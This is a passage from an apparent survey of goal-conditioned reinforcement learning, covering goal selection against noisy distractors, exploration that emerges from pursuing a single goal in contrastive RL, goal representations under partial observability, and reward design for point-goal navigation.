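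A table of states is impossible for the robot arm, so the researchers used an existing method that follows the same idea. Three neural networks estimate the value of each goal, and the agent favours goals for which their estimates differ. It is unlikely to choose a goal if all three estimates indicate that the arm can reach it, or all three indicate that it can't. This version drops the limit on D(g) and has no guarantee. Combined with relabelling, it learned pushing and lifting faster than relabelling with goals sampled uniformly. Its advantage was especially clear when the researchers widened the range of training goals tenfold for pushing and fivefold for lifting, which put many goals out of reach.

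### Goals from a television

An agent that works from camera images can use its past images as goals, but some of them may show things it can't control, such as noise on a TV screen. If the agent picks rare images as goals, it will pick the ones of TV noise.

*GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) tested this in a simulated apartment with three rooms and 14 objects. The agents could turn on a TV that showed a random picture from a set of 50,000 and switched to another with probability 0.1 per step. They chose goals from images they had seen, favoring novel ones, and their reward was the negative distance between the features of the current image and those of the goal. One agent, which measured novelty by counting similar images, chose a goal with the TV on in 80% of its attempts. Its performance fell during training as it forgot goals it had learned.

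Hindsight relabelling would make the problem worse. If an episode ends with a certain picture on the screen, relabelling marks turning on the TV as the way to get that picture, although turning it on again has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of showing it. The TV then works like Blier and Ollivier's freeze action.

GRIMGEP adds a filter based on learning progress. The agent can't measure progress for each picture separately, because it will hardly ever see the same one twice. It therefore sorts its past images into clusters of similar ones and keeps a history of its performance for each cluster. The learning progress of a cluster is

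|average performance in the older half − average performance in the newer half|.

If the agent's performance in a cluster over the last eight rounds was 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its learning progress there is |0.2 − 0.55| = 0.35, the difference between the averages of the first four and last four rounds. Learning progress stays near zero for a cluster of TV pictures because the agent never gets better at producing them. The agent favours clusters with high learning progress, then uses its usual preference for novelty to pick a goal within the chosen cluster.

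Kovač and colleagues tested the filter on the counting agent and on two versions of Skew-Fit, a method that favours images with a low probability under a learned model. They scored performance from 0 to 1 by how well the objects in view at the end of an episode matched those in the goal image. The 20 test goals did not include the TV. Each figure is an average over 15 runs.

| Goal selection | Performance without filter | Performance with filter | TV goals without filter | TV goals with filter |
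|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.15 | 0.48 | 80% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, weaker preference for novelty | 0.33 | 0.52 | 45% | 10% |
| Skew-Fit, stronger preference for novelty | 0.37 | 0.54 | 23% | 15% |

The filter helped in all three cases, but learning progress was not the only reason. When the counting agent picked clusters at random, it also stopped choosing too many TV goals, because TV pictures made up only some of the clusters. But many of the other clusters showed the clock in front of the starting position, and the agent rarely chose goals farther away. With learning progress, it moved on to the other rooms once it stopped improving near the start.

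GRIMGEP clusters the images with a network that other researchers had trained to recognise everyday objects, which restricts the method to realistic scenes. An agent that had to learn from scratch which images belong together might not separate the TV from the rest of the room as cleanly.

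## Why pursuing one unreached goal produces exploration

The agents in the previous section practised on many goals of varying difficulty. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent one hard goal to pursue in every episode, with no reward, no demonstrations and no easier goals along the way. A simulated robot arm trained this way learned to move its hand, then to push a block, then to pick it up, all before it had ever put the block in the right place. Liu and colleagues had expected the method to work poorly, for two reasons. Until the agent has reached the goal, its value estimates for that goal are meaningless, so they shouldn't be able to train a policy. And nothing in the method appears to make the agent explore.

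### Skills before the first success

The method is the contrastive learning described earlier, with one change. A network called the *critic* turns a state and an action into one list of numbers, φ(s,a), and a later state into another, ψ(s_f). It computes a score for the pair, φ(s,a)·ψ(s_f), by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. The policy, or *actor*, learns to choose actions with a high score for its goal.

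Agents of this kind usually collect data by pursuing a range of goals, but this agent always pursues the same one. Its policy still trains on many goals, through a form of hindsight relabelling.

Liu and colleagues used three tasks with a simulated arm and a spiral maze. To measure the difficulty, they first ran an agent that acted at random, and it never succeeded.

| Task | Random episodes without a success | Average attempts until the single-goal agent's first success |
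|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The agent learned each of the arm tasks in all five runs. On all four tasks, it succeeded considerably more often than an agent that pursued a hand-picked mixture of easy, medium and hard goals.

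The single goal did not help other algorithms. Liu and colleagues tried soft actor-critic, a standard method, with a 0/1 reward (with and without relabelling) and with a detailed reward for partial progress. They also tried RIS, which learns to propose subgoals halfway to the goal. These agents rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the spiral maze.

Some of the single-goal agent's early behaviour had little to do with its task. It punched the lid until the lid flipped over, and pushed the block far away. Different runs found different solutions. One agent pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin, while another lifted the block and dropped it gently. Once an agent succeeded reliably, it moved the object to fewer new positions.

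Training the policy on the single goal alone made the results worse, which counts against the explanation that the agent explored well because it specialised in that goal. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists with a single network that took the state, action and goal together and produced a score. The agent no longer explored effectively, so the lists seemed to matter, but the team could not explain how.

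### A reward the agent never calculates

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues offered an explanation a year later in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They scale every list to length 1, as DISCERN does. Their explanation depends on ψ(s)·ψ(g), the similarity between a state and the goal.

Their first theorem assumes that the list for a state and action is the average of the lists for the states that follow:

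φ(s,a) = E[ψ(s_f)].

Contrastive training helps make this assumption hold, because it pulls φ(s,a) towards the lists of later states. Bastankhah and colleagues support the assumption with two idealised cases. In the first, episodes share no states. In the second, the lists are long and point evenly in all directions, and the two sides are equal up to a positive factor, which doesn't change which action scores highest.

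The rest is substitution. Training picks the state t steps later with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, so

φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f)·ψ(g)] = (1 − γ)·E[ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …].

Apart from the constant 1 − γ, the right-hand side is a discounted return in which each state s gives a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g). An agent that chooses the highest-scoring action therefore behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting states that resemble the goal. This also answers the first objection. Before the agent has reached the goal, the score poorly estimates its chance of getting there but still favours some actions over others.

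But if the lists never changed, the agent could stay in the most goal-like state it found, much as agents that get a positive reward for closeness hover next to the goal.

### How failures lower the similarity

An untrained critic gives nearly all states similar lists, so almost every state starts out resembling the goal. The second theorem describes what happens while the agent explores a region that does not contain the goal. It assumes that

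- the goal's list ψ(g) stays fixed,
- every recorded list starts as the same multiple of ψ(g) plus independent random noise, and
- the lists are long, the training batches large and the learning rate small.

Training then very probably ends with all the recorded states at a similarity of 0 to the goal.

Training shrinks the component of each state's vector along the goal's vector, ψ(g), because a component that all the states share doesn't help the critic tell them apart. Each update pulls a state's vector towards its correct match and pushes it away from the others. Along ψ(g), the pull and the pushes cancel because all the vectors have the same component in that direction, so only the rest of the vector grows. When the critic scales the vector back to length 1, the component along ψ(g) gets smaller.

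For example, a list with a component of 0.8 along ψ(g) and 0.6 at right angles to it has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. If the updates raise the second component to 1.07, the length becomes 1.33. Dividing by 1.33 gives components of 0.6 and 0.8, so the similarity to the goal falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal appears in the recordings as a later state. The critic then moves the lists of states on the successful path towards ψ(g), which raises their similarity to it. Bastankhah and colleagues do not prove that the match will be complete, but in their experiments, similarity was consistently high along a path from the start to the goal.

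The second theorem also doesn't cover every case in practice. A real agent discovers a maze room by room, so the lists in its recordings do not all start out alike. Liu and colleagues also did not scale their lists to length 1, the step that shrinks the similarity in the proof.

### An example with three cells

Suppose the starting cell opens onto three cells, A, B and C, and the goal lies out of sight behind C. We choose the initial similarities and update sizes for convenience.

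| Stage | A | B | C | Preferred cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | A |
| After failures at A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.75 | B |
| After failures at B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | C |
| After reaching the goal through C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 | C |

The agent tries A first, and A's similarity to the goal drops as in the calculation above. B is now the most goal-like cell, so the agent tries it next. After the agent's failures there, B's component along ψ(g) is still 0.78, but its perpendicular component has grown from 0.63 to 1.04. This increases B's length to 1.3, so its similarity falls from 0.78 to 0.78/1.3 = 0.60. A's similarity also drops a little further, because the critic now has to distinguish A from B, whose list started closer to the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues saw the same effect when their agent entered new rooms.

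The agent then tries C, the only cell left, and finds the goal behind it. If the critic adds half of ψ(g) to C's list, the component along ψ(g) rises from 0.75 to 1.25, while the rest stays at 0.66. The new length is 1.41, so the similarity becomes 1.25/1.41 = 0.88. The agent now returns to C because it has succeeded there. In practice, the policy favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the best one, so it wouldn't search the cells in a strict order.

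### Testing the explanation

To test whether the effect depends on neural networks, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version that didn't use them. It stored a separate list of 16 numbers for each state, and they told the agent where every action would lead. The agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. As the theory predicts, the states the agent had visited most became the least similar to the goal before its first success and the most similar afterward.

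They then replaced the lists with a table that had one similarity value for each pair of states, and trained it in the same way. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal and ended with a low success rate. This is probably because the training rule changes the table's value for a state and the goal only when the goal appears in the recordings, so failures have no effect on it. With lists, any change that separates a state from its neighbours can also change its similarity to the goal.

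In another experiment, the agent's goal was a random list of numbers that belonged to no state in a four-room maze. The similarities still fell, first in the rooms the agent visited first. The agent eventually covered the whole maze, and it moved at random once every similarity had reached zero. Liu and colleagues saw less exploration when they gave their neural-network agent an impossible goal in a maze. Their agent seemed to head for the goal, then got stuck and left many states unvisited. A network gives nearby positions similar lists, so the places closest to an impossible goal may have stayed attractive, but neither paper tested this.

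More direct evidence comes from changing the lists by hand. Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of states in one room the same list as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and it often detoured through the patch even in episodes where it reached the real goal. When they instead gave a whole room the opposite list, −ψ(g), the agent avoided the room during and after training and found another way to the goal. They suggest using this to keep agents out of unsafe areas. When they moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal partway through training, the agent went to the nearest region of high similarity, even when there was a shorter path to the goal itself.

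The choice of goals during data collection also mattered. One experiment in the maze with the imaginary goal set the similarity of two small patches to zero from the start. The single-goal agent avoided the patches, and the similarity of the places it visited kept falling. A second agent, which pursued a new random goal in each episode, entered the patches. The critic then had to distinguish the older states from these dissimilar ones, which kept the older states from moving away from the goal. Even after training converged, the older states' similarity was not close to zero, and the agent often got trapped in small areas where similarity was slightly higher. But the random goals in this experiment were arbitrary lists, not states the agent had reached, so we can conclude little from it about the goal-selection rules in the previous section.

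### Optimism in an older algorithm

The cycle resembles the *R-MAX* algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), in which the agent starts with a model where every action in every state gives the highest possible reward. The agent always follows the best policy according to its model and corrects the model as it learns. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) describes what the agent stores for each state and action: the reward, how often each next state followed, and a label that starts as "unknown". After enough tries, the label changes to "known" and the agent replaces its optimistic guess with what it has observed.

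In the three-cell example, with a maximum reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, an unknown cell appears to be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Once the agent has tried A often enough and received nothing, A loses this value and the agent moves on. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) explains why this leads to good behaviour. The best policy in the model either is nearly the best in reality or takes the agent somewhere it doesn't know yet.

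High initial similarity serves the same purpose as the optimistic reward in R-MAX. R-MAX provably reaches a nearly optimal average reward in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but Bastankhah and colleagues have no such guarantee for single-goal exploration and name this as a limitation. In the worst case, the version without a neural network would have to search every state. Bastankhah and colleagues also studied only tasks with a goal to reach, not rewards in general.

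However, a guarantee doesn't make an algorithm fast. Rao and Whiteson note that R-MAX often performs poorly in practice because its first tries in each state are random. R-MAX also keeps separate records for every state, whereas with a neural network, one failure can lower the similarity of a whole neighbourhood of states, so the single-goal agent may not have to visit every part of it.

The two methods also collect different data. A single-goal agent reached the goal consistently when it learned from another single-goal agent's recordings instead of its own, but inconsistently when it learned from R-MAX's.

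### Distance or novelty?

Before the agent first reaches the goal, the similarity is a poor measure of distance to the goal. It starts high nearly everywhere and falls where the agent has been, much like a count-based bonus. An agent that leaves a real shortcut to visit a region more similar to the goal is not following the temporal distance. After the first success, the similarity is highest along a path that leads to the goal, and the reward works much more like a reward for being close to it.

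Even in the first phase, though, the reward depends on more than novelty. The single-goal agent avoided patches with low similarity even though it had never visited them, whereas a count-based bonus would have drawn it in. Bastankhah and colleagues also compared the single-goal agent with an RND agent that received both a novelty bonus and a 0/1 reward for the goal. They tested both agents in three versions of a four-room maze and measured how much of it each one visited in 300,000 steps. One version had the noisy-TV room mentioned at the beginning, where an extra coordinate changed at random. Another let the agent move freely in a third dimension that it did not need.

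| Maze | Cells | Visited by single-goal agent | Visited by RND agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 121 | 90% | 82% |
| Noisy TV | 371 | 36% | 91% |
| Unneeded dimension | 1,331 | 40% | 65% |

The single-goal agent explored the ordinary maze slightly more thoroughly and wasted less effort on the additions, though it still wasted some. In the last maze, it visited about 530 cells, but only 121 cells lie on the same level as the start and the goal, so at least 410 of the cells it visited were off the level it needed.

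The similarity seems best described as an optimistic guess about how close the agent is to the goal. The agent seeks novelty as long as the guess is wrong, and seeks the goal once it has evidence. Unlike a novelty bonus, the similarity rises again along the path that led to the goal. The designer of the single-goal agent doesn't have to choose a weight β for exploration, because the same score produces both exploration and goal-reaching.

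### Teams with a shared goal

In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) extended the method to teams. They tested it in simulated battles based on the video game StarCraft II, where each unit is a separate agent that sees only part of the battlefield. All the units use the same policy network, but each acts on its own observations. Their shared goal is to reduce the enemies' total health to zero.

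The comparison methods received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. IPPO and MAPPO are team versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows each method's highest average win rate during training, in per cent, over five runs.

| Battle | Shared-goal contrastive learning | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines on each side | 94 | 36 | 0 |
| 8 marines on each side | 84 | 0 | 0 |
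| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the battle with stalkers and zealots on each side, two methods designed for rare rewards, MASER and LAGMA, had win rates of 1% and 0%. Adding random noise to MAPPO's actions or network, or rewarding it for varied actions, produced no wins. The original experiments with these methods also gave bonuses and penalties for damage during the battle, so these results show how the methods cope with a rare reward, not how well they can play.

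The teams also learned skills before their first win. In the battle with two stalkers and three zealots, the units first fled to the edge of the map, where the enemy destroyed them. Later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies. By 2 million steps, still without a win, they had tried several strategies, and by 4 million they had learned to retreat between shots and to concentrate their fire. IPPO's units kept acting more or less at random.

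The advantage was smaller when the starting positions and unit types changed from battle to battle. MAPPO's final win rate was higher than the shared-goal team's with five units, but lower with ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the variation itself made the other methods explore more.

In another experiment, several agents controlled one robot, each moving part of its body. A simulated four-legged ant spent 271 of 1,000 steps at its target, compared with 235 for a single contrastive policy and 7 for IPPO. The targets varied between episodes, so the result supports contrastive learning in general more than the use of a single goal.

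### Longer tasks

Pursuing a distant goal directly becomes less effective as the task gets longer. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) had agents build towers of cubes in a simulator without any reward. Ordinary contrastive learning did about as well as their method, C-Slerp, on towers of two cubes, but fell further behind as the towers grew.

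C-Slerp uses the critic's lists to calculate waypoints between the current state and the goal. It plans more of them when the goal is farther away, and the agent pursues the farthest one it seems able to reach. In a task where forces act directly on the cubes, C-Slerp learned to stack eight. Without waypoints, or with a fixed number of them, it made little progress on that task. Two novelty methods, RND and one based on prediction error, never built the eight-cube tower in a billion steps.

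Park and colleagues also repeated the single-goal test with a simulated ant in two mazes, placing the goal at the most distant point. Of the five existing methods they tried, only ordinary contrastive learning and L3P, which plans a route through a graph of learned landmarks, ever reached the goal. C-Slerp had a higher success rate than either.

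## Goals and surroundings that are only partly observed

Most of the agents described so far received a complete state as their goal and could fully observe their own state. Real tasks are often vaguer. Someone who wants a cup on the table may not care where on the table it stands. A photograph of a goal also shows irrelevant details, such as the weather and passers-by. A robot looking for a lost key doesn't know where its target is. Each of these situations affects what the distance has to measure.

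### Goals that leave some features open

Suppose the agent in the walled grid has to reach any cell in column 4, so its goal is a set of five cells. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines every goal as a set of states that are desirable for the task. The temporal distance d(s,G) to a set G is the expected number of steps until the agent first reaches any state in G, so the earlier recursion still holds, except that the distance is 0 everywhere in G. From column 3, row 1, the shortest distance is 5, because the agent enters column 4 through the gap in row 5. If a designer picks column 4, row 1 to stand for the whole column, the distance rises to 9. An agent that has just come through the gap has done what the designer wanted, but it gets no reward for success and has to walk up another four cells.

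A fully specified goal can be impossible to reach. For example, a robot's full state might include its battery charge. If the designer copies the goal from a recording made with a full battery, the robot can never match it, because moving uses up charge.

When outcomes are certain, d(s,G) is the distance to the nearest state in G. When outcomes depend on chance, it can be shorter than the distance to any single state in G. For example, rolling an even number with a die takes two throws on average, but rolling a four takes six throws. An agent that commits to one state in G can therefore waste time even if it chooses the nearest one.

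Researchers use a function f that keeps only the features that matter for the goal. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a robot with position x, y, z and a goal that fixes only x and z. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how the 0/1 reward and the negative distance can both use f(s) in place of the full state. But the negative distance can then leave the agent without guidance. If the goal fixes only the position of a box, the distance between features stays the same while the robot arm moves towards the box. The temporal distance d(s,G) falls, because s includes the arm even though G does not specify it.

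Features that a goal leaves open can cause trouble when another goal follows. A robot that has to pick up a mug and then fill it may grip the mug over its opening, which achieves the first goal but blocks the second. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022) divides the states that achieve a goal into those from which the agent can reach the next goal and those from which it can't. The distance to the set of states that achieve the goal doesn't distinguish between the two groups unless the designer removes the second group from the set.

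### Goal images with outside noise

An agent can't tell from an image alone which of its features matter. DISCERN learned from experience to match the submarine and ignore the fish. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) proposed a more general solution, which is to describe a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. The table describes two goals in the walled grid this way, using their distances from three starting cells.

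| Goal (column, row) | Steps from (1,1) | Steps from (3,1) | Steps from (5,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| (4,1) | 11 | 9 | 1 |

The two goals have almost the same coordinates but very different lists, because the wall separates them. Two photographs of one place under different skies should have the same list, since the clouds don't change how long it takes to get there.

Park and colleagues prove that the full list of distances contains enough information for the best policy, because the agent can prefer actions that lead to states closer to the goal. They also prove that two observations of the same underlying state have the same list, whatever noise they contain. The second proof assumes that each observation can come from only one underlying state, and that the agent succeeds by reaching that state, even if the picture differs. The distances remove the noise only if success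 is defined without it. If success also required the clouds to match, every photograph would have its own list.

A complete list is impractical for a robot. Park and colleagues instead train a value estimate from recordings, V(s,g) = ψ(s)·φ(g), where ψ and φ each produce a short list of numbers. They give φ(g) to a separate policy in place of the original goal. The table shows percentage success rates on the OGBench benchmark when the policy is trained with GCIVL.

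| Task | Original goal | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 tasks without images | 34 | 41 |
| Moving two cubes | 35 | 60 |
| Ant dribbling a football | 47 | 31 |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 26 | 40 |
| 4×4 button puzzle, from images | 65 | 0 |

The dual representation's score of 0 probably has little to do with distances. The network can overlay the original goal image on the current image and compare them directly, but using a representation means compressing the goal image first. When Park and colleagues made the original policy process the two images separately, it also scored 0. They also added random noise to the goals in three environments after training, and the policies with the dual representation handled the noise better.

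Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether the distances were responsible for the gains. In deterministic mazes, they could replace the learned distances with exact ones calculated from the map. They also tried giving each maze cell a fixed list of random numbers, which identifies the goal but contains no distances. These are the success rates for the ant in the large maze, again with GCIVL.

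| Description of the goal | Description of the agent's position | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 15.7 |
| Learned distances | Original | 32.2 |
| Exact distances | Original | 30.0 |
| Random numbers | Original | 31.9 |
| Original | With position features | 71.0 |
| Learned distances | With position features | 83.9 |

Random numbers worked as well as exact distances as intrinsic rewards. Exact and learned distances were compared nine times across mazes and algorithms. Six comparisons showed no clear difference, exact distances did better in two, and learned distances did better in one. Sakib and colleagues also corrupted the exact distances until they ranked faraway goals roughly in reverse order, and success fell by 5 to 6 points, which was within the margin of error.

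Changing how the agent perceived its own position had a much larger effect. The position features in the table are 256 sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates, which make nearby positions easier for the network to tell apart. Even random numbers helped when they described the agent's cell, with scores about 40 points higher than when the same numbers described the goal. Sakib and colleagues don't know exactly why this helps.

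The exact and random lists depend only on the goal's cell, so they leave out the ant's joint angles, which the original goal includes. Leaving them out may explain much of the lists' advantage over the original goal, although nobody has tested this.

The two studies are compatible. Sakib and colleagues tested mazes with coordinates and clean goals, while some of the largest gains from the dual representation were on cubes and images. The position features did not help with manipulation tasks or in the simple point maze, and they have not been tested on images. The 2026 study did not settle whether distances protect against noise. Both studies changed how the goal is described, not the reward, so an accurate distance may still matter for an agent that rewards itself for progress.

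Removing noise doesn't help if the image doesn't identify the place. *VLD* (2025), which uses a distance learned from images to steer a wheeled robot, reports failures in which the goal image was ambiguous or the robot's view looked very similar to it although the goal was far away. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) reports that a drone reached 84% of its goals in an unfamiliar real environment, but its first image had to overlap with the goal image. If nothing in the goal image is in view, the agent has to search.

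### A hidden target in a corridor

An agent stands at position 5 in a corridor that runs from 0 to 10. The target is equally likely to be at either end, and a sign at position 6 shows which.

One definition of the distance averages over the places where the target might be. This gives ½·5 + ½·5 = 5 at position 5 and ½·4 + ½·6 = 5 at position 6, so the expected progress from stepping to the sign is zero.

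Without the sign, the agent walks to one end and finds the target there half the time. The other half, it also has to walk the length of the corridor, so it takes 5 + ½·10 = 10 steps on average. With the sign, the agent first takes one step to position 6, which brings it no closer to the target on average, and then takes either 4 or 6 more. The average is 1 + 5 = 6 steps, four fewer than without the sign.

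The next table compares the two plans from other positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the target | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steps if the agent tries the left end first | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Steps if the agent goes to the sign first | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The average distance is the same everywhere, so it can't guide the agent. A useful distance must be the expected number of steps under the best policy that an agent with the same information could follow, which is the smaller of the bottom two numbers in each column. From position 2, the agent should try the left end, and from position 5 it should read the sign.

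We can write this distance as a function of the agent's belief b, its probabilities for everything it can't observe, together with what it knows about its own position:

D(b) = 1 + min E[D(b′)],

with D = 0 once the agent has reached the target. The minimum is over the agent's actions, and b′ is the belief after the next action and observation. Reading the sign now reduces the distance from 6 to 4 or 6, an average of 5, so the step earns an expected progress reward of 1. A step to the left raises the distance from 6 to 7 and earns −1. If the sign is right only 80% of the time, the agent should still follow it, but has to turn back in a fifth of cases, and D at the start is 8.

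D(b) is at least the average distance, because an agent that doesn't know where the target is can't do better on average than one that does. At the start of the corridor, D(b) is one step more than the average distance.

### Approximating the belief

Planners often use the average distance because it is easy to compute. A method called QMDP calculates the value of each action as if the agent could see everything, then averages these values over the agent's belief. According to *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the current action, so the method is unsuitable when the agent has to gather information.

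In our corridor, QMDP rates left and right equally. It does worse if we move the sign into an alcove one step to the side of position 5. Entering the alcove raises the average distance from 5 to 6, so QMDP never enters it, even though reading the sign there would cut the journey from 10 steps to 7. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves more generally that planners of this type skip any action that is useful only for the information it brings, and lose at least the value of that information minus the cost of the action.

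This matters less when the agent often gets information without looking for it. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) studies a search for the hidden source of a smell. QMDP was effective there only when the source emitted particles at a relatively high rate, which lets the agent pick up the smell often along the way.

Calculating an exact belief takes too much computation for most robots, so agents usually have a network with memory that condenses the past into a list of numbers. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this can work because the belief depends only on the history of observations and actions, so a policy that takes the whole history as input has all the information the belief would provide. In the corridor, the memory only has to hold what the sign showed. Without that memory, position 5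 looks the same before and after the agent has read the sign, and no function of the current observation can give the right distance for both.

The same change works for learned distances. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) starts from a model of how much discounted time an agent will spend in each future state, a quantity closely related to the successor distance. It then replaces the states with stretches of history, which networks with memory summarise. Another option is to train the memory to report a belief explicitly. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) found that a simple version of this approach helped when conditions changed after training. Using hidden information from the simulator as a training target for the belief had not yet been shown to help.

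### A training reward from hidden information

During training in a simulator, the reward can use information that the agent never sees. The main example is *point-goal navigation*, in which the agent starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a point it knows only by its coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east. The agent has no map, so it knows the straight-line distance but not the length of the shortest path.

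Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained a network with memory on this task for 2.5 billion steps, the equivalent of 80 years of human experience. It took 64 graphics processors less than three days. The agent had a camera and a sensor that gave its exact position and heading relative to the start. It could turn by 10 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the target. For each action the reward was

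r = (reduction in shortest-path distance) − 0.01,

with distances in metres, so a step straight along the shortest path earned 0.24. At the end the agent also received 2.5·SPL. SPL is 0 for a failure and otherwise the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's own path. An agent that walks 12.5 metres where 10 would do has an SPL of 0.8.

In the corridor, suppose each cell is a metre long and there is no discounting. The progress rewards telescope, so they add up to 5 whether or not the agent reads the sign. The penalty of 0.01 per step gives reading the sign an advantage of only 0.04. The average SPL is 0.86 with the sign and 0.67 without it, which adds about 0.48 to that advantage. The simulator's distance therefore doesn't lead the agent away from the sign, even though the step towards it makes no progress on average. But the agent learns to read the sign from the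 rewards for efficiency, and the larger of these, the SPL reward, comes only at the end.

Copying a teacher that knows where the target is can be worse in this respect, because the teacher would walk straight to the correct end every time and never show how to use the sign.

With a depth camera, one of the agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues reached the target in 99.9% of episodes in buildings it had never seen. With only an ordinary colour camera, an agent succeeded in 99.1%. The most efficient agent had an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 0.969 in the same buildings and 0.948 on the official test. Its paths were nearly as short as those of a planner with the full map, so it could have made very few wrong turns. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to exploit regularities in the floor plans of homes and offices. If so, its expectations about buildings made up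 for most of what it couldn't see.

A blind agent with only the position sensor managed short routes, but its SPL was 0.3 on routes of 20 to 25 metres, compared with 0.95 for the agent with the depth camera. Without the position sensor, the agent with the colour camera had an SPL of only 0.15 after the full 2.5 billion steps. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) later examined what blind agents remember.

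The reward is only partly intrinsic. It measures progress towards a goal, but the simulator computes it from a map that the agent doesn't have. In a real building without a map, the reward can't be computed, so the robot can use what it has learned but can't keep learning in the same way. A designer also chose the targets and the distance function, which makes the reward extrinsic by Aubret and colleagues' definition. The results show that agents can learn very well from a good distance, but they don't show that an agent could have produced that distance itself.

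### Point-goal navigation since 2019

The task with perfect sensors is solved, as another agent had reached 100% success on the same test buildings by 2022. Researchers had meanwhile moved to a version with noisy cameras, imprecise movements and no position sensor. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (2021) that agents with 99.6% success in the original task succeeded in only 0.3% of episodes in the noisy version.

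Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) found in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* that the agent struggled because it lost track of where it was, and so of where the target was. When they gave it its true position but left the other noise in place, it succeeded 99.8% of the time. They then trained a second network to estimate the agent's movement from two successive images, and used these estimates to update the target's coordinates after every step. This raised the best published success rate from 71% to 94%, and SPL from 0.53 to 0.74. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the challenge's organisers considered the task solved and discontinued it, since even agents with perfect position sensors reached an SPL of at most 0.76.

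Point-goal navigation has since become a component of larger systems. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) finds objects by other means and then uses a ready-made DD-PPO policy to navigate to them. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) trains a general navigation model on data that includes 984,000 point-goal examples.

The task is still difficult outdoors. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) trained sidewalk robots without a distance reward, by imitating 4,565 hours of human driving from 35 countries. In 125 kilometres of tests in four countries, doubling the number of training locations cut failures by about 15%. But the policy trained without local data still needed 0.86 interventions per 100 metres.

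Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, returned to rewards from hidden information, this time for a four-legged robot that receives the target's coordinates only once, at the start. It has to keep track of the target by sensing its own movements. In the mazes, the progress reward is proportional to

max(0, d_best − d)/d_start,

where d is the number of maze cells left to the goal and d_best is the smallest number so far. The robot earns something only when it gets closer than ever before. Backing out of a dead end therefore costs no progress reward, and moving back and forth earns none, unlike in the bicycle experiment.

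The simulator supplied hidden information in two other ways. A network that estimates values during training received a map of the maze and of the area already explored. The policy's memory was also trained to predict the robot's speed and the positions of the start and the goal, with the true values as targets. In hard mazes, the robot reached the goal in 99.6% of simulated episodes, compared with 70.9% without the prediction of the goal's position. A variant that received the true positions throughout did only slightly better. On a real robot, with no further training, the policy stopped on average 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the goal. So an estimate trained on hidden information can be accurate enough to replace that information, at least when the robot is given the goal's position at the start.

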